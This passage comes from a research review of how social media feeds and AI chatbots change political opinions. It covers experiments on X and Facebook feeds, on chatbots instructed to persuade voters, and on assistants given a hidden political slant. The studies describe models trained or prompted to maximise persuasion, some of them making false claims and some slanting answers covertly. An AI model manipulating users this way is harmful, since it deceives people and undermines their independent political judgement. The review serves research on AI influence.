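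People on the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw different material. On Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, uncivil posts fell by almost half, and posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

Participants' opinions did not measurably change. Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on the issues, or in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The samples were large enough to detect a shift in affective polarization of about 0.03 SD, so the null result on that measure rules out all but very small effects.

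Two companion experiments changed the feed in other ways. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This greatly reduced the political news they saw and lowered their knowledge of the news, but did not change their political attitudes. The other cut posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third and had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes the researchers had named in advance.

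Critics have questioned these studies on two grounds, the first being the researchers' independence from Meta. According to Princeton SPIA, Meta could reject a research question only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. But Michael Wagner, the professor the project appointed to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous while judging that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

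The other criticism concerns the algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. In separate Facebook data, they found that these sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that, for part of the experiment, showed less news from untrustworthy sources than usual. This weakens any claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. It matters less for the finding on attitudes, although the ordinary algorithm might have had a different effect.

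The experiments also changed only the participants' own feeds. Their friends still used the algorithm and passed on what it had shown them, so the results cannot show what would happen if Facebook switched the algorithm off for everyone.

### Switching the algorithm on at X

Gauthier and colleagues could test switching in both directions, without X's cooperation, because X let each user choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The algorithmic feed was the default, and 76% were using it, while 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In the final survey, 4,965 people answered questions about politics.

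Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. In an evenly split yes-or-no vote, that would equal a shift of 6 percentage points, with a range of 2 to about 10.

The table gives the averages, in per cent, that Gauthier and colleagues report for all four groups. The first row shows how closely people's policy priorities matched issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

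| Measure | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lacks a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on raised the first three measures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points, but switching it off did not significantly change any of them. The switch-off comparison involved about three times as many people, so a reverse shift of the same size would have been easy to detect.

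Party identification and affective polarization did not change in either direction. Switching the algorithm on changed a combined measure of the two by −0.004 SD. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaign messages affected ballot measures more than contests between parties. People can change their minds about an investigation or a foreign leader without changing their party affiliation, which mostly determines how they vote in a general election.

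### Why switching off may not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. For example, a woman who switches from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one might see a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of, like it, and follow him. If she later switches back, she will still see his posts, because the chronological feed shows everyone she has chosen to follow, including people she found through the algorithm.

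Some participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed. In the group that started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the share who followed any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on following liberal accounts or news outlets. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched than in the feeds of those who never had, though this comparison covers only the minority who ran the browser extension.

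This could reconcile the two sets of results. Most participants in the Meta experiments had presumably used the algorithm for years before the researchers switched it off. If it had influenced whom they followed and what they believed, three months without it would not have removed those accounts or beliefs. So finding no effect from switching it off doesn't show that the algorithm never had one. In the table, people who switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers after seven weeks as people who had used it all along, which is consistent with this explanation. That comparison is only suggestive, because the long-term users had chosen their feed themselves.

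The explanation has gaps. Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred persistence by comparing different people. New follows also seem too few to explain the whole shift in opinion. More people changed their view of Zelensky than began to follow a conservative account, although some who already followed one may have added others. Much of the immediate change probably came from reading the algorithmic feed. If so, it might fade for people who turned the algorithm off without having followed anyone new.

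The platforms also differ. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, the algorithm showed people less political content than the chronological feed did. On X in 2023, it showed them more, and conservative content made up more of the increase. Facebook's algorithm may have had little partisan effect to undo. An experiment that switched Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it would distinguish between the two explanations, but Gauthier and colleagues note that such evidence is still missing for platforms other than X.

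### How firm the X result is

The evidence for the shift comes from only 1,206 of the 4,965 participants, those who started on the chronological feed. They were split into groups of 626 and 580, and a difference of 5.5 percentage points in a group of about 600 is about 33 people. The plausible ranges are wide, at 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities, 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations, and 1.8 to 13.0 for Zelensky.

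The researchers also measured many outcomes, which raises the risk of chance findings. They had registered the experiment in advance, and they dealt with this risk by combining every question on policy and current news into the single index that moved by 0.12 SD. If the feed had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. The whole result is therefore unlikely to be an accident, but the true effect could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large.

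People who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news. The researchers decided at random who would switch, so these differences do not bias the comparison within the group, but they do limit how far the result applies to everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on these characteristics and still found an effect only from switching the algorithm on. They concede that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could lead people both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently to the algorithm.

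The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. The algorithm seems to have pushed people further in a direction they already favored, which may explain why opinions moved but party identification did not. The researchers surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks, when they were still supposed to be using their assigned feed, and have not reported whether the change lasted.

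Even with these limits, the experiment is stronger evidence about real influence than the search experiments in which Americans chose between unfamiliar Australian politicians. Participants used a real platform in their own time, and they had seven weeks to hear the other side elsewhere on issues that were in the news. The experiment makes it plausible that a politically slanted feed can shift some users' views on political issues by a few points.

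### Reordering hostile posts

Switching between two feeds changes many things at once, including the topics, the authors and the time people spend. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one factor. Their experiment ran on X for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, and *Science* published it in 2025.

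Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their original feeds.

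People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both effects are only just statistically distinguishable from zero. They were similar for Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X. Anger and sadness changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

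This seems to contradict Gauthier and colleagues, who found no change in feelings towards the parties. The size of the intervention may explain the difference. In the group shown fewer hostile posts, exposure to them fell by 91%, while X's own algorithm and its chronological feed differ much less. A company that wanted to change how its users feel about the other side could probably have a larger effect by targeting particular posts than its ordinary ranking has by accident.

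*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger experiment that tested whether such effects grow over time. It assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives promoted posts that people on both sides might value, and one added news from credible outlets. Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by only 0.03 SD, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

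The effect after six months is no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after one week. The comparison is rough, because the new rankings were different and worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used their phones had less exposure to them. Still, the six-month effect was nowhere near 26 times the one-week effect. Epstein and colleagues suggested that repeated exposure to slanted search results might have a far larger effect than a single session. The feed experiments give little support for such steady growth, at least for feelings about parties, which are hard to change.

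### Content pushed at users and content they request

People can receive political posts on X without asking for them or taking any interest in politics. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded were political, under either setting. Piccardi and colleagues found that 32% were political among their participants, who viewed an average of 158 posts a day. At 158 posts a day, the rise of 2.9 percentage points in conservative posts that Gauthier and colleagues estimated after adjusting for differences between users would add four or five conservative posts a day, or more than 200 over seven weeks.

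An assistant mostly answers what it is asked. Someone who uses it for recipes and spreadsheets may see no political content for weeks, however slanted its political answers are. A company could make its assistant raise politics unprompted, but users may notice, as they did when Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball. The 0.12 SD effect found on X can't be applied directly to assistants, because it reflects the steady supply of political posts in a feed.

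Each encounter with an assistant might influence a person more than an encounter with a feed. Someone who asks a question will probably read the answer, while someone scrolling through a feed skips most of what appears. X's algorithmic feed also still showed a mix of views, with more liberal posts than conservative ones, so people could see replies and rival views. An assistant writes a single account in its own words and can leave out the other side. None of the feed experiments measured the effect of such an answer, so they don't show whether a stronger effect per encounter would make up for fewer encounters.

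The mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues propose for persistence also depends on a feature that assistants lack. Users who follow an activist on X continue to be shown his posts. A conversation with an assistant doesn't set up a similar feed, even if the assistant has a memory feature. A user might start reading a website that the assistant often cites, which would have a similar result, but these experiments offer no evidence on how often that happens. Otherwise, a shift in opinion has to last without a continuing supply of similar content to reinforce it.

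The difference between switching on and switching off does matter for the design of experiments on assistants. Suppose researchers give a neutral assistant for a month to half of a group who have used a slanted one for two years, and find no difference in opinion between the halves. The slant may never have had an effect, or it may have changed people's opinions in the first few weeks of use. To tell these apart, researchers need people who have not yet used the slanted version. They also need to save the answers participants receive, because a company can change its model in the middle of a study without announcing it, as Meta did with its feed in 2020.

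## Experiments with chatbots told to persuade

Researchers have tested how much a single conversation with an assistant can change someone's mind by instructing a chatbot to argue for a position and paying people to talk with it. The chatbot argues as persuasively as it can, and nearly everyone in the experiment receives the argument. An assistant that only leans to one side when answering ordinary questions would probably change opinions less per conversation, so these experiments give an upper range for the effect slant might have.

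### Nineteen models and 707 political positions

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part in three experiments. They rated their agreement with a statement about British politics from 0 to 100, chatted by text with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. In the treatment groups, researchers instructed the model to persuade each participant of one of 707 positions, balanced between left and right. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants had to complete two turns and could continue for up to ten. The average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

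The leading models of the time moved average opinion by about 9 to 12 points. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest effect, at 11.8 points, followed by the larger GPT-4.5 at 10.5, xAI's Grok 3 at 9.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 8.6. These are points on the rating scale, although the researchers call them percentage points. Across all the conditions they tested, the average shift was 9.4 points for all participants and 15.2 for those who had disagreed at the start, who had more room to move than people who already agreed.

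A 200-word persuasive message, which a campaign could print on a leaflet, produced about two-thirds of this effect without any conversation. Participants who only read the message moved by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved participants 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which neither interactive exchanges nor messages customised to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. A gain of about 3 points is easy to miss in a smaller experiment, which may explain the disagreement with other studies.

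### What made the models more persuasive

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points in a head-to-head comparison. That difference must come from post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. A company could change how persuasive its assistant is through a routine update, even one made for other reasons.

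Hackenburg and colleagues also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would shift opinion most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one. This added 2.3 points for open models, whose internal settings anyone can download and change, and 0.6 points for leading commercial models. It raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Groups with little money could therefore produce chatbots this persuasive. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference.

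Personalisation mattered least, increasing persuasion by an average of 0.43 points and by no more than 1 point with any method. The researchers gave some models each person's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. A company that wanted to push all its users in one direction would lose little by giving everyone the same arguments.

The instructions made a bigger difference. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which involves asking people about their experiences and listening.

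Telling the models to use facts also made them less accurate. Overall, a fact-checking model with web access rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Instructions to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o and, in one of the experiments, from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1, while getting 30% of its claims wrong.

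Falsehoods don't seem to explain why the chatbots persuade people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). When the researchers told one version of Llama to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

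### Voters choosing between candidates

Policy positions are easier to shift than votes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., *Nature*, 2025) tested whether chatbots could shift voters' preferences between candidates in three real elections. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump.

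The pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters 1.5 points towards Trump. About 1 in 21 participants who initially opposed Harris said after the conversation that they would vote for her, and about 1 in 35 who initially opposed Trump said they would vote for him. Among all participants, including each candidate's existing supporters, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after the pro-Harris conversation, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 percentage points after the pro-Trump conversation.

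These shifts are two to three times the 0.7 points that Coppock and colleagues measured for a campaign advert. The comparison is loose, because a three-round conversation takes more attention than an advert and the two studies had different participants.

The chatbots also made supporters of the candidate they promoted more inclined to vote. Lin and colleagues report that Trump supporters rated their chance of voting 2.6 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.4 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris one. Neither chatbot made the other candidate's supporters less inclined to vote.

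Effects were larger around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. In Canada, the share intending to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points after a conversation in his favour. The share for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points when the chatbot arguing for him could use facts freely. The gaps between groups that heard opposite sides were wider, at 8.4 points for Carney's share and 9.8 for Poilievre's. These gaps combine the effects of persuasion in both directions, much as Epstein's vote manipulation power does, so they overstate the effect one slanted assistant would have.

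A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced double-digit shifts. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025). The contrast with the American presidential race matches Kalla and Broockman's findings on ordinary campaigning.

In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stay factual. In a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". So asking one model to argue both sides doesn't guarantee that voters get equally good arguments. Inaccuracy did not clearly make the right-leaning chatbots less effective, though. The pro-Trump chatbot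 moved fewer voters than the pro-Harris one, but the pro-Poilievre chatbot moved at least as many as the pro-Carney one.

### How the leading models compare

Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison tested whether some companies' chatbots are more persuasive than others. For the second experiment, in November 2025, they recruited 6,157 Americans who had a view on the minimum wage or on college tuition for immigrants. Each chatbot argued against the participant's view. The table shows the effect on a yes-or-no measure of support, in percentage points. It gives the result for both kinds of prompt combined, then separately for a plain instruction to persuade and for Hackenburg and colleagues' prompt asking for facts.

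| Model | Both prompts | Plain prompt | Prompt for facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude also came first and Grok last in most comparisons in the earlier experiment, which used mostly older models. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, the gap between the top and bottom models was 6 points, which is large enough to matter. But the prompt could matter more than the company. GPT-5 with a plain prompt scored higher than any other combination of model and prompt, but it scored near the bottom with the prompt for facts.

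These figures can't show whether chatbots have become more persuasive since the 2025 study in *Science*. That study measured movement on a 100-point scale among people of all opinions. Chen and colleagues instead counted people who switched sides, and in this experiment they recruited only opponents. The newer chatbots' lead over campaign adverts is firmer evidence of progress. It extended beyond college tuition to the minimum wage, where four models averaged 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert watched by an earlier sample.

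All four models in the November experiment had larger effects when they argued for the liberal position. Claude moved 26.2% of opponents towards supporting the policies, but only 11.8% of supporters away from them. Chen and colleagues caution that different people heard each side, so the cause may be the models, the participants or the choice of issues. The models almost never declined the task. Across both experiments, the researchers found one conversation in which a model, Claude, set out both sides instead of arguing for its assigned side.

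### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Campaigns have always been able to hire skilled persuaders, so how much chatbots change depends partly on whether they persuade better than people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

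The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers and 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

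The table shows how far each group shifted opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic, in points on a 100-point scale. It also shows how much more the AI models shifted opinion than each group did.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
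| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached in two four-hour sessions, practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their results could have been due to chance. No debater or online worker had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

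The format favored the AI. Everyone had to type, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting, so debaters could not use prepared text. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Canvassers normally work face to face, where their manner and appearance matter. The result is therefore weak evidence about doorstep conversations or advice from a friend, but it does apply to AI assistants, which people mostly use by typing and which give long, immediate replies.

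### Does the volume of claims explain the effect?

Hackenburg's team and Lin's team both favour the explanation that chatbots persuade by making many checkable claims. In the *Science* study, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

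In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed one group of AI persuaders to the debaters' typing speed and cut their messages to about the same length. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People rated the slowed AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, while ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in their effects. After adjustment for the number of claims, there was no measurable difference between human and AI persuaders.

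Lin and colleagues tested the explanation in Canada by telling some chatbots to argue without facts or evidence. Those chatbots raised the share intending to vote for Poilievre by 2.5 points, compared with 7.2 points for chatbots without that instruction.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the number of claims. Slowing the AI changed its speed, the length of its messages and the number of claims it made, all at once. If each claim added a constant 0.3 points, removing 25 of them would have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. Later claims may add less than early ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a ban on facts may also make a model argue worse in general. The ban made no significant difference to voting intentions for Carney or for either candidate in Poland.

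The results of Chen and colleagues fit the theory least well. They used the same prompt for facts that had performed best in the *Science* study and found no overall benefit in either of their experiments. With GPT-5, the prompt nearly halved the persuasive effect. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Use of named sources and numbers had no association with opinion change. Suggestions for concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. These suggestions may be a consequence of persuasion, since a chatbot has more reason to suggest a phone call to someone who is already changing their mind.

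The number of claims made is a good explanation of why AI was more persuasive than human experts in typed conversations, and of much of the difference in persuasiveness between the models of 2024 and early 2025. It is a poor guide to how an instruction to add facts will affect a newer model. To the extent that the explanation holds, a slanted assistant could persuade people without sounding like a campaigner, because assistants already make many claims when they answer ordinary political questions, and the slant could lie in which claims they choose.

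### Signatures and donations

All these results rely on stated opinions, but in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, chatbots tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

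The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, prompting the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the most effective of eight strategies for increasing support for the petition, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of any strategy. A prompt that let the chatbot combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. Across the strategies, effects on opinion and signing were not significantly correlated. A moderate correlation would have been hard to detect with only eight strategies, whose effects on signing were fairly similar, but the first experiment also found no significant correlation across 15 combinations of model and prompt.

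Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. This resembles the American election experiment, in which chatbots persuaded opponents and made supporters keener to vote. An assistant could therefore help one side by encouraging its supporters to act, without changing anyone's opinion. However, signing a petition takes a minute and these participants could do it straight after the conversation, whereas voters have to remember to act days or weeks later.

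In the last experiment of the contest with human experts, the canvassers had the advantage of a familiar cause, since their firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

### What remains after a month and after ten

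In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained one month after people had talked with GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect in the US election experiment lasted a month. If the effect on voting intentions fades at the same rate as the effect on ratings, the 2.1-point gain for Harris would shrink to about 0.7 points after a month, no more than the effect Coppock and colleagues measured immediately after people watched an advert.

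The contest with human experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants rated the same positions again, most about ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When people who had talked about Save the Children received a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

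Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months can't simply be participants telling researchers what they want to hear. That is fair for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't explain the other 11, which faded. Some people probably changed their minds and drifted back, while others may have moved the slider out of politeness towards a partner who had just spent 15 minutes making a case.

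Someone who uses an assistant daily could encounter its persuasion repeatedly, which might renew the effect as it fades. These experiments don't test that. The eight-week study by Velez and colleagues comes closer to testing this, and it also compares overt and covert persuasion in the same group of people.

### Paid participants, assigned topics and no opponent

All participants in these experiments were paid. In the *Science* study, people kept talking well beyond the two turns required for payment, which suggests that many found the discussion interesting, but they had already set the time aside. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on their findings. They say it is unclear how far people will sustain demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey, and that the long, information-heavy conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to bring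 about. The poor response to Chen and colleagues' adverts on Meta's platforms supports this concern.

A referee made a related objection before *Nature* accepted the election study. According to the journal's peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the referee thought people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than other voters. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem.

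The researchers also chose the topic of each conversation, but everyday users mostly choose their own. Those who choose politics are probably better informed than most, and knowledge makes people somewhat harder to persuade. In the contest with human experts, the AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

In these experiments, no opponent rebutted the chatbot. Even in the contest with debaters, each participant heard from only one persuader at a time. In an election, voters who hear the case for one candidate soon hear the case for the other, and opponents can attack the source as well as the argument. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) tested the second possibility. When ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, it was less persuasive if they believed it was politically biased. A company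 whose assistant became known as partisan could lose influence over the people it wanted to convert.

Most of these conditions make the measured effects larger than everyday ones, but at least one may make them smaller. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them. People who expect persuasion can discount it, whereas users of a slanted assistant may believe they are getting a neutral answer.

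## Experiments with assistants whose slant is not announced

Most people open an assistant to get something done, such as looking up an issue or drafting a letter, and don't expect an argument. Several research teams have tested slanted assistants on tasks like these without telling participants about the slant. Some experiments used a hidden instruction to set the slant, and others measured the effect of whatever lean ordinary models already had.

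### Explaining an issue and dividing a budget

Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 Americans online, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each person used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that had a liberal instruction, a conservative instruction or neither. They completed two tasks with it, sending at least three messages in each and about five on average.

In the first task, people formed opinions on two obscure topics. One was a topic conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. The other was one liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, which bans trade in illegally taken wildlife. People used the chatbot much like a search engine. Four in five began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion.

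Opinions moved towards the chatbot's side, even when participants had started on the opposite side. On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift among both Democrats and Republicans, compared with the neutral one. On the conservative topics, the liberal chatbot more than doubled the odds of a more liberal shift in both parties. Republicans did not become measurably more supportive of conservative topics after talking with the conservative chatbot, probably because they already supported them. On liberal topics, the liberal chatbot had no measurable effect beyond that of the neutral one, which also moved people in a liberal direction.

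In the second task, participants played a city mayor and divided a budget among four services. The chatbot commented on their first allocation and discussed it with them, and they then submitted a final one. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot leaned against their own party.

| Group | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
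| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Each group moved about 8% of the budget from its own party's priorities to the other's between the first and final allocations. Four of the eight changes also differed significantly from those made by people with the neutral chatbot: education in both groups, veterans among Democrats and public safety among Republicans.

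Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget. Participants were only playing mayor and had no voters to answer to, and copying an adviser's figures is an easy way to finish the task, so the result is better evidence of how people use advice than of lasting political views. The result is still relevant because officials and their staff also ask assistants for advice.

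Fisher and colleagues also used GPT-4, a newer model, to label the budget conversations. The three chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques, but the conservative one emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised equity and vulnerable residents. A check for false claims or aggressive rhetoric could miss this kind of slant.

### Summaries of history and search results

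The history experiment by Shu and colleagues involved no conversation. Its 1,912 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, read about the Seattle strike and the student protests. There were four versions of the text: Wikipedia's, GPT-4o's default summary, and two that GPT-4o produced after the researchers instructed it to adopt a liberal or a conservative outlook. The table gives the average opinion on related issues afterwards, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

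| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences from Wikipedia are statistically significant across the whole sample. The liberal summary moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by 0.18 to 0.21 points each. The conservative summary had a significant effect only on conservative readers.

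The default summary had no significant effect within any of the three groups. Splitting the sample leaves fewer people in each comparison, so a small effect could easily be missed. But Shu and colleagues also weighed the evidence for an effect against the evidence for no effect, and the balance moderately favoured no effect in each group. The evidence that latent slant changed opinions is therefore much weaker than the evidence for instructed slant. The default summary and the Wikipedia article were also separate texts, so they may have differed in more than their politics.

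Both events were left-wing protests, which might make them unusual. In further tests without readers, GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of other events, such as anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans.

The senior author, Daniel Karell, says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are "modest but could compound" for frequent users. The default summary's effect of 0.14 SD is close to the 0.12 SD that Gauthier and colleagues measured after seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed. But Shu and colleagues asked their questions right after people read about the same subject, and they did not test repeated use.

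Search engines now place AI summaries above their results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, rather than recommending a candidate as Epstein's answer box did. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance than people who saw none.

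### Suggesting the next words

Autocomplete tools in email and word processors suggest phrases that the writer can accept or ignore. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested biased suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 people (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026).

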